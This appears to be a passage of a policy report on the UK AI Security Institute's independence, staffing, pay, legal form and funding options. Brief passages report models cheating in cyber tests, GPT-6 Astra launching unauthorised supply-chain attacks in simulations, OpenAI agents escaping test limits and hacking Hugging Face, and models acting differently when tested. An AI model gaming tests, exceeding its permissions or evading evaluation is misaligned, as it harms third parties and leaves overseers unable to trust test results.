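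AISI has been much blunter about the models. In July it reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber abilities, and in August it disclosed the Mythos 5 incident, including its own part in it. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks targeted the software supply chain, the code that other people build into their own products. AISI named the model in the headline when it badly needed OpenAI's cooperation.

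These publications are good evidence that AISI will criticise a company it depends on. They don't rule out that AISI softened its findings, because readers see only what it decides to publish. The September report came out more than three weeks after OpenAI released Astra. AISI described the work as a new evaluation, so it may have needed that long to finish, but outsiders can't tell. For each model, AISI could publish the date it got access, the date it gave the company its findings, and a general description of anything it removed at the company's request. This would reveal few secrets and make long delays much easier to spot.

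Some of AISI's staff may also be more cautious the next time they have embarrassing findings, even if nobody asks them to be. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI published its embarrassing report on Mythos 5, and staff will have noticed the timing. The American request is a better explanation than revenge, especially since Anthropic went on working with AISI on the incident.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

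People can create a conflict of interest even when the institutions are separate. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep his post at ARIA.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how the government had assessed the conflict before agreeing to it and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having the person step out of particular decisions. She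 requested a reply by 18 September.

Recusal works best when a conflict is narrow. Clifford could leave the room when ARIA discussed a grant to one of Anthropic's competitors, but a chair also helps to set priorities and learns which ideas look promising years before they become products. That knowledge could help an AI company even if Clifford never passed on a document, and Onwurah did not accuse him of passing any on in the letter.

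The case affects AISI only indirectly, since ARIA doesn't judge whether Anthropic's models are dangerous. It would matter more if the two bodies worked closely together, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend. They want AISI to help set ARIA's research priorities and lend it technical staff in areas such as verifying what an AI system is doing. A lobbyist for a company that AISI tests would then chair one of AISI's main research partners.

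Onwurah's letter also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough and whether the government was considering new legal requirements. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The letter came before Politico's story, so her committee was already questioning the voluntary basis of AISI's access.

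### Depending on Washington and Downing Street

AISI has worked with its American counterpart since 2024, when the two agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That autumn and winter they published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the best closed American models on cyber tasks. The partnership continued while other parts of the American government restricted what foreigners could see.

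This gives AISI allies in Washington who know its work, but it makes the institute look less neutral elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Chinese developers may doubt its neutrality because it assesses their models jointly with an American agency. AISI could make a stronger case by publishing its methods and testing American models just as rigorously.

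AISI's dependence on its own ministers is easier to overlook because they supported it in 2026. Narayan helped restore its access, and Burnham made its warning public. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent their letter on 29 November. AISI posted it on its website the next day, and Downing Street also published it. AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

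That is a frank message from people who need the companies' cooperation, but it was also useful to Burnham, who wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safety in 2027. It therefore doesn't show how AISI would behave if its findings embarrassed the government. The Cabinet Office is responsible both for AISI and for getting the civil service to use more AI. If AISI found a serious fault in a model that ministers had just bought for thousands of officials, the Cabinet Office would have more reason than any other department to keep it quiet.

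## Can the institute keep its technical staff?

To challenge an AI company's account of its own model, AISI needs people who understand such models about as well as the company's researchers do. Most such people could earn more at the company. AISI has still built a technical staff of more than 100 in three years, partly because the government let it depart from the usual civil service rules on recruitment and pay. But many of its senior specialists joined on fixed terms, and at least 15 of those terms should end in 2027.

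### Hiring without open competition

Civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in an open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, to exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that AISI asked for help in 2024. It wanted to hire people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the team's work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

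The Commission responded with a pilot of "Class Approvals". A department usually needs permission for each senior person it appoints without a competition. A class approval covers several appointments of an agreed kind before the department knows whom it will hire. AISI could use it only for certain types of role, and had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use and offered the arrangement to other organisations.

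Exceptions are fairly common. The Civil Service Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025) reports that the Commission considered 442 across government between January and November 2025. Class approvals are rare. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 AISI appointments that departments reported between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several engineers, because a job with a high enough salary is listed whatever its grade. All 15 were temporary and approved for 24 months.

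AISI needs the Commission's permission to extend any of these. The list leaves out lower-paid staff and anyone whose name is confidential, so 24 months may not be typical of the whole institute. AISI's technical job adverts from summer 2026 don't mention a fixed term. None of the 15 was on loan from a company, so they work only for the government while they test a company's models. The Alvey Directorate, by contrast, relied on engineers whom GEC and Plessey would take back.

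This way of hiring depends on a regulator's continued goodwill. In 2024, after public interest in several appointments elsewhere in government, the Civil Service Commission reviewed how departments used the exceptions they could grant themselves. It was largely satisfied but asked for tighter controls, according to the Commission's *Exceptions*. A scandal in another department could therefore make it harder for AISI to hire. The allowance belonged to DSIT, so the Cabinet Office presumably had to take it over or negotiate a new one.

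### What AISI can offer

The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advert that closed in August 2026, lists five pay levels for technical staff, from £65,000 to £145,000. Roughly half of each salary is a "technical allowance" on top of base pay. At Level 4, the total salary is £85,000 to £95,000, of which £47,355 is base pay. The government's pension contribution is 28.97% of base pay only. At the top level that comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if it covered the whole salary.

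The allowance doesn't protect staff from slow pay growth. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert that closed in June, offered the same total salaries as in August but lower base pay. By August the Level 4 base had risen by £3,160 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. This added about £915 a year to the pension contribution but left the total salary unchanged. If AISI handles every civil service pay rise this way, its offers will fall further behind the companies' each year.

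The government has been more flexible about pay for senior posts. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, from June, offered £100,000 to £162,500. The director shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, for whom the institute's *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the director general responsible for the institute was to earn no more than £174,000. Ministers were therefore willing to pay a scientist at least £56,000 more than the official above them.

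AISI still pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who don't say by how much. The research officer's salary is a rough guide to the market, since the government probably wouldn't have offered almost 60% more than its top technical level if good candidates would accept less. AI companies also tend to give staff shares, which a ministry can't match.

The longer researchers accept lower pay, the more income they give up. Suppose a Level 5 researcher earning £110,000 at AISI could earn twice as much at a company. Working for AISI would cost that person £220,000 before tax over two years and £440,000 over four. Many people might give up the smaller amount for interesting work but not the larger.

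AISI's adverts therefore emphasise benefits other than pay: models that nobody outside the companies has seen, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI and became its chief scientist, gives these claims some support in *Reflections on AISI*. He had expected most useful safety research to happen inside AI companies, which have deeper access to their models, but now calls that "a bad take". He thinks company safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of approaches, and he found far more scope for independent research at AISI than he expected. He also found that government bureaucracy got in the way less as AISI produced results. Irving was encouraging people to apply for his job, but he was also leaving it, so he had less reason than most managers to exaggerate AISI's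 merits.

Access to unreleased models is a less dependable attraction, because the companies control it. If the American restrictions of September 2026 had lasted, AISI would have lost one of its best arguments to recruits, as well as the ability to run some of its tests.

Security rules also reduce the number of possible recruits. The August post required a clearance that normally requires applicants to have lived in Britain for the past five years. That rules out many people now working in California, and vetting makes it hard for the institute to hire as quickly as a company that can take someone on in a week.

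The career ladder is short, because Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary and there are few research posts above them. According to the Commission's list, AISI does pay some researchers and engineers at the level of a civil service director without making them run a division. The old scientific civil service promoted exceptional scientists in much the same way, but it also gave them permanent jobs.

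### The arithmetic of short stays

The AI Safety Institute's job adverts give different figures for its size. The spring 2026 advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, gives a total of around 250 staff, while the June advert for a director gives about 200. Both totals include policy and operations staff as well as technical staff.

If an organisation stays the same size, the number of people it must hire each year is its headcount divided by the average stay in years. A team of 100 needs 50 new people a year if members stay two years, and 25 if they stay four. The table assumes that AISI hires at a steady rate and that everyone stays for exactly the average time.

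| Team of 100 specialists | Everyone stays two years | Everyone stays four years |
|---|---|---|
| Hires needed each year | 50 | 25 |
| People in their first six months | 25 | 12 or 13 |
| Average experience at AISI | One year | Two years |
| People with more than three years' experience | None | 25 |

Real teams are less regular, because some people leave early and others stay for a decade. If staff leave at random and stay two years on average, about 22 of the 100 will have been there for more than three years. If they stay four years on average, about 47 will have been. So a few people who stay much longer can preserve a good deal of knowledge, but a strict two-year limit would prevent that.

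The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire quickly. It took on 23 researchers in its first winter, according to its *Third progress report*, a rate of more than 50 a year. Sustaining that rate is harder than reaching it once, when the organisation is new and exciting. Growing from 100 specialists to 150 over two years would also take 25 hires a year, on top of replacing anyone who left.

Some problems also take longer than two years to understand. The Huawei testers needed about six years to get complete source code, and a team on two-year terms would have changed completely about three times in that time. AISI stores some of its knowledge in software, including its testing framework, Inspect, and a chatbot that answers questions using internal documents. A new tester can use these to learn how AISI ran an earlier test, but is less likely to find out why someone doubted the result.

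### Where people go

AISI doesn't seem to publish a turnover rate, so the evidence is mostly about individuals. Two of its most senior technical people, Irving and Jade Leung, gave up full-time jobs there in 2026. Irving was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit for AI safety research. He said he would continue to advise AISI.

Neither leader left for a better-paid job at an AI company, but their departures are weak evidence of why other staff leave, since a software engineer who joins OpenAI has less reason to publish an essay about it. Irving's plans fit Cavanaugh and Camilleri's warning that AISI faces growing competition from American nonprofits, which can offer independence and are not bound by civil service pay.

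AI companies also lose people. Tech Brew (2026) reported that half the founders of Elon Musk's xAI had left by February 2026. Some experienced researchers will therefore always be looking for somewhere new, and AISI has a chance to recruit them even if it can't outbid their old employers.

Under the government's business appointment rules, a department can make former civil servants wait before starting an outside job or limit what they do in it. DSIT publishes its decisions about special advisers, the two lower grades of senior civil servant and staff at equivalent levels. A Level 4 researcher is unlikely to appear in those decisions, so the public can't see how many AISI testers have gone to companies whose models they tested.

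The rules also apply to former ministers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments noted in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that AI had been a significant priority of his government. The committee closed that October and the Civil Service Commission took over part of its work, so the Commission now helps regulate both how some people enter government and what they do after leaving it.

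### Is it good for testers to move between government and companies?

Some staff turnover is useful, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left an AI company in 2023 has never seen from the inside how it trained its 2026 models. Leung told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology was moving compared with the institutions that had to respond. AISI employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, who know how such companies work and whom to call when a test goes wrong.

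People who leave can still be useful to the state. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe British testing companies and research organisations that have formed around AISI, including Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. A tester who moves to one of them will probably keep working on similar problems. The Commission has a separate exception for former civil servants, so AISI may be able to rehire some leavers without a competition.

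Testers may be judging companies they hope to join, and fixed-term contracts make this conflict of interest worse. A researcher whose contract ends in April 2027 will probably spend the previous winter looking for work while still testing the most likely employers' models. A reputation for finding faults may help the researcher get hired, since companies need people who can break their models. The temptation to go easy on a company is probably greater in decisions nobody outside the institute will see, such as whether to spend another week on a test that might embarrass it.

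A six-month ban on joining a tested company would reduce the conflict. But it would rule out some of the most obvious employers just as a two-year contract ended, so AISI would probably have to pay people during the ban or accept fewer applicants.

Rotation suits some jobs better than others. An engineer who builds testing software can do valuable work in two years and hand it over. The head of testing needs to remember what a company promised last time, and the chief information security officer has to earn the trust of companies nervous about lending their models. The Commission's list gives both the same 24 months as the engineers. The advert for a director sets a non-binding expectation of at least three years.

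### Will AI agents reduce the need for specialists?

AISI already expects its researchers to hand work to AI agents. Its June advert required every candidate to be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate" them and check the quality of their output. The August advert says frontier models can work independently for days "with increasing reliability".

If agents allowed 50 specialists to do the work of 100, AISI would need only 25 hires a year even if people stayed two years. Doubling the average stay of 100 specialists would reduce hiring by the same amount. But with half as many specialists, each would be responsible for twice as much of the institute's work, so losing one would do more damage.

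There is little sign so far that AISI needs fewer people. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) said AI tools saved 57% of its staff an hour or more a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. An hour a week doesn't replace anyone, but the figure covers the whole department, and people who write software all day probably save much more. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* still listed jobs for engineers and sought possible research directors. AISI also has more to do, because more capable models need longer and harder tests.

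Relying on agents also makes AISI more dependent on the companies it tests. Many of the best agents run on those companies' models, and AISI could lose access to them as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Open-weight models would avoid this risk but make weaker agents.

Someone who can tell when an agent is wrong also needs to check its work. Models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so AISI can't safely rely on one model alone to judge another. People usually learn to spot such problems by running tests themselves. If agents take over the simpler tests, AISI will have to reserve some for its Level 3 recruits, even when an agent could run them faster.

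## Which legal forms and funding have kept technical bodies alive and competent?

AISI could offer longer contracts without any new law, but even permanent staff could lose their jobs if the government closed it. Political scientists have counted which public bodies governments close and which they keep, and their results show roughly how much a statute or an independent income protects a body.

### How often governments close public bodies

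*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He counted it as alive if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger organisation. By that definition, AISI has survived so far.

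Lewis then estimated what affected a surviving agency's chance of closing in a given year. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in any year as those the executive set up alone. The risk rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget made no clear difference.

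If an agency without a statute has a 4% chance of closing each year, it has a 44% chance of lasting twenty years. Halving the annual risk to 2% raises that chance to 67%. A statute probably helps less than Lewis's estimate suggests, because politicians are more willing to pass a law for an agency that already has many supporters. Lewis also left out research institutions and purely advisory bodies, the two groups that AISI most resembles.

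*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) examined 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 closed or merged. A British prime minister with a majority can usually get a law repealed, but a change in the government's political position had almost no effect on whether bodies survived. Legal form mattered much more. Bodies with their own staff and executive functions were about 46% less likely to close in a given year than advisory committees. Regulators had about half the risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups, which Greasley and Hanretty explain by arguing that closing a regulator damages a government's reputation for keeping its promises. Bodies whose main purpose was expertise also seemed safer, but that result could be due to chance.

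Executive agencies run services for a department and legally remain part of it. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied them between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those in the news. Meeting performance targets did not protect an agency, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget were somewhat safer. AISI is also part of a department, so these findings are probably a better guide to its present position than the more comforting ones about arm's-length bodies.

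The largest British cull of public bodies began in 2010, when David Cameron's coalition government reviewed 901 of them. According to *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015), it proposed to end 192, merge 118 into 57 and reform another 171. Ministers said they would keep any body that did precise technical work, made impartial decisions about public money or established facts independently of politicians. AISI could make a good case under the first and third tests, but a parliamentary committee found that departments had applied the tests inconsistently. O'Leary found that advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely to survive than others, while the party that had created a body made no significant difference. Many of the bodies the government wanted to end had a statutory basis, so it passed a single Act in 2011 to cover them. The bill's slow and difficult passage through Parliament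 gave those bodies time to find defenders but didn't save all of them.

A body can also survive but lose part of its job. Labour set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after a decade of food scares, because the agriculture ministry had been both promoting farming and policing food safety. The agency soon showed its independence by declining to back ministers' claims about organic food. In 2010 the coalition considered abolishing it, but instead removed its responsibility for checking that food matched its label and for labelling policy, where it had argued against retailers' interests. When horse meat was found in ready meals a few years later, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes, as Greasley and Hanretty recount.

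### Five technical bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Income | Steady users | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office | Executive agency | Charges to government and other customers | Armed forces, airlines, emergency services, the public | Permanent scientific posts |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Part of GCHQ, which has a statutory basis | Mainly the intelligence budget | Departments and operators of essential services | Permanent posts in a much larger agency |
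| US Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress, 1972 | Annual vote of Congress | Committees of Congress | Small permanent staff, with outside panels |
| Alan Turing Institute | Independent charity | Research grants and partners | Universities and some departments | Research posts that often depend on grants |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute | Roughly $10 million a year | Federal agencies and AI companies | Small specialist team |

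The Met Office, Britain's weather service, has a fairly weak legal form but has lasted since 1854. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Public bodies* lists it as an executive agency, so no Act guarantees its existence. It has belonged to the Board of Trade, the Air Ministry, the Ministry of Defence and several business and science departments, all of which needed its forecasts. It survived losing its BBC contract in the 2010s because it had many other customers. Its scientists also do their own research, and anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. AISI has no equivalent check, because a model that passes a test may not misbehave until years later, if it ever does.

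The Met Office became a trading fund in 1996, a public body that covers its costs by charging for its work. The defence laboratory DERA was also a trading fund before most of it became the company QinetiQ. Income from customers can therefore protect a public body from funding cuts, but it can also make the body easier to sell.

The NCSC was created in 2016, but British governments have employed people to protect official communications since 1919. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ the job of advising on the protection of information, and doesn't mention the NCSC. A prime minister could scrap the centre's name without a vote, but GCHQ would still have the duty, the money and most of the people. That helps to explain why the NCSC could stop certifying products in 2019 without breaking up its technical staff. But GCHQ's secrecy would make it harder for an AISI inside it to publish,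 and to recruit anyone who could not get the strictest security clearance.

The Office of Technology Assessment shows that a statute cannot keep a technical body alive without funding. Congress created the office by law in 1972 to advise on science and technology, and gave its board equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. It produced several hundred reports and cost a little over $20 million a year towards the end. Some members complained that its studies took too long, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats. After winning both houses in 1994, the Republicans wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. They stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. Congress was the office's only customer, so nobody else was likely to pay for it once Congress lost interest.

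Five universities and a research council founded the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as a charity in 2015. Its trustees run it, and ministers cannot order them to change its research. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, nevertheless wrote to its chair asking for a focus on defence and national security and for changes in leadership, and warned that the government might review its long-term funding. The chief executive announced her departure that September. Kyle's complaint was reasonable, since the institute had spread its work over many subjects and some of its staff had criticised how it was run. But the episode suggests that a charity's legal independence gives it little protection from a dominant funder.

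The American body closest to AISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a move away from regulation. He did not need a vote in Congress, just as Kyle had not needed one in Parliament four months earlier. CAISI remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept testing models for cyber and biological risks. LawAI (2026) puts its budget at roughly $10 million, a small fraction of AISI's £66 million.

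CAISI works with AISI but doesn't control American policy on access. One bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, 180 days to define which models are capable enough to threaten national security, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The bill would also require developers to report within seven days any attempt by those models to escape oversight. The White House may also consider an independent regulator, according to a report in Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Such a regulator could become a regular user of CAISI's tests, or it could replace CAISI.

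### The British government's position

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government has not introduced the law this seemed to promise. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing in Parliament but said that legislation could eventually play a part, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

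In October, ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complained that ministers added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which probably left MPs and peers a single day, 26 October, to examine it.

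By 30 November Andy Burnham was putting more emphasis on an international agreement. He told MPs there was evidence that AI had helped in the previous week's cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry, and said he wanted a G20 deal on AI in 2027, The Straits Times reported. The October clause covers the government's powers over companies, so a future government could keep those powers and still close AISI.

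### Staying in the Cabinet Office or leaving it

If AISI stays where it is, it keeps its direct line to the Prime Minister and can take on new work without waiting for Parliament. That makes officials less likely to hold back a warning, as they did with Huawei. But a prime minister could still close AISI, as Thatcher closed the Central Policy Review Staff. AISI would also remain in the department responsible for getting the civil service to use AI, which is close to the conflict of interest that led Labour to take food safety away from the agriculture ministry.

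Ministers could reduce these problems a little, without an Act of Parliament, by making AISI an executive agency like the Met Office. It would then have its own chief executive, published accounts and a written agreement with its parent department, so outsiders could more easily spot a quiet budget cut. Ministers could still close it, and James and colleagues found that they often close executive agencies.

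The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI an independent, non-regulatory arm's-length body. It would develop methods for testing frontier models, promote international standards and support outside assessments of AI companies' safety practices. If Parliament wrote these duties into an Act, a minister could no longer rename or redirect AISI with an announcement, or divide it up in a Whitehall reorganisation.

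Parliament has already done something similar for ARIA, the research funding agency. The 2022 Act that created ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. A later Parliament could repeal this, but the government would have to argue for the repeal in public. A similar clause would have helped the review staff, and perhaps the Ministry of Technology's laboratories. It would not have helped Alvey, which ended when its money ran out. Nor would it protect a body's budget or remit. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its budget while its Act remained in force, and the Food Standards Agency lost part of its remit but kept its name.

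An Act also takes time. Labour won the 1997 election with a promise of a food agency and opened it three years later. ARIA took almost two years from announcement to launch. AISI's staff might spend much of a similar period drafting rules and negotiating with their parent department instead of testing models. Afterwards its director would probably see the Prime Minister less often, since ministers are less likely to include a body they don't run in their decisions.

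Some distance from ministers would be useful. In 1991 the Independent Television Commission, a statutory body, refused a licence to an existing broadcaster. Thatcher wrote to the losing company's chairman that she was "only too painfully aware that I was responsible for the legislation". AISI may one day have to disappoint a politician who supported its creation in the same way. An arm's-length body could also employ specialists on its own terms, which might make it easier to offer permanent jobs, though the Treasury would still watch senior pay.

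### Powers to compel testing

A legal right to inspect would have helped the Huawei centre get complete source code and the Post Office get Fujitsu's records, provided the inspectors knew what to ask for. It would also protect AISI's access if a company decided that testing was no longer in its interest. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that companies could decide this as models become more dangerous, partly because a company that ignores an AISI warning about a risk may be easier to sue for negligence.

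The October clause might be less useful for testing models before release. Smith explains that a model and its developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier when, for example, an energy company or data centre uses the model. A power that depends on British customers using a model may not apply until after its release. The law would also have to define what a test covers. eWeek points out that a model on its own is very different from an agent with internet access, passwords and permission to run programs. AISI's accident in the summer happened in a test of such agents.

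Compulsion could make companies less helpful in other ways, since their lawyers might give inspectors only what the law requires. Companies could also delay British releases or withhold them altogether. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. According to Smith, it found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law requiring frontier testing in those years, so something else must have caused its 7%. The extra four percentage points in the EU are at most a rough indication of the effect of stricter rules, because the EU also has different privacy and competition laws.

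Nor would any British power stop the White House from asking American companies to withhold their models again.

### A separate regulator

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and step in when harm appeared. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute accepts that AISI has world-class technical staff but sees a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The Huawei centre had the same gap, because it had no say in what telephone companies bought.

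A separate regulator would let AISI keep its friendlier relationship with AI companies. The companies might still worry that anything they told AISI would reach the regulator. Ritchie considers this a serious concern and would keep the two bodies apart, with strict limits on what AISI could tell the regulator. AISI already keeps companies' secrets from existing regulators, and financial services have dealt with similar problems for decades.

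Overly strict limits on what AISI can tell the regulator would bring back the gap the regulator was meant to close. If AISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon but could not tell the regulator, the regulator might approve the model. AISI could instead keep ordinary findings confidential but report dangers above a published threshold. Companies would know in advance which results AISI would report, though they might dispute whether a finding met the threshold.

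The NCSC already works with regulators in a similar way. Under a 2021 telecommunications security law, Ofcom checks whether network companies meet their legal duties and can fine them, while the NCSC provides technical advice. The NCSC can therefore discuss a weakness with a company without also deciding whether to fine it.

The main practical problem would be staffing. The regulator would need its own specialists to understand AISI's tests, or it would have to take AISI's word for them. It would recruit from the same small pool of people as AISI, and might well hire AISI's own staff. A new regulator would also take years to set up. Of the options here, it would do the most to make someone act on a test result, but it would do little for AISI's own budget or legal position unless the law required the regulator to use AISI's work.

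### Who should pay

A research grant, like the Turing Institute's, keeps a body some distance from ministers and lets other scientists judge its work. Such funding might have protected the Ministry of Technology's laboratories from a change in industrial policy. But a research council made the Lighthill cuts, and it was free to decide that it had better uses for the money. AISI would also have to compete with universities for grants, and reviewers who reward publications might undervalue a test whose results have to stay secret. Applying for grants would also slow AISI down when it needed to test a new model urgently.

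A multi-year Treasury budget, which AISI has now, is quicker and keeps AISI close to ministers. It would have prevented the confusion over the Edinburgh supercomputer, but not the end of Alvey, which also had several years of funding. Almost two years passed between the first planning for Alvey's successor and the final decision. If the next decision about AISI took as long, ministers would have to start by spring 2028 to finish before the present plans end in 2030. They could avoid a fixed end date by extending the budget every year, so that AISI always knew its funding for the next three or four years, but the Treasury dislikes giving up that much control.

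Ministers could instead charge the AI companies. O'Leary notes that British regulators largely fund themselves this way. If six developers split the cost of AISI's current £66 million budget equally, each would pay £11 million a year. They could easily afford it. LawAI cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a package worth €190 million. A levy would protect AISI from some Treasury cuts, and it would have reduced the pressure on ministers to save money by closing Inmos-style experiments or small advisory units.

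A levy would not protect AISI if the industry paying it declined. Apple and pear growers funded a statutory research council through a levy from 1989, but the industry shrank, a review criticised the council's work, and the government dissolved it in 2003. AI companies are growing, so the greater danger for AISI is relying on only a few of them. If one of the six withdrew from Britain, AISI would lose a sixth of its budget. Companies that pay for tests may also expect a say in them, as Huawei had in its centre's budget.

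Parliament could weaken that influence by fixing the levy in law and having the Treasury collect it and pay AISI an agreed sum, however much the companies paid. The companies would then have nothing to bargain with, but AISI would again depend on the Treasury to pass the money on.
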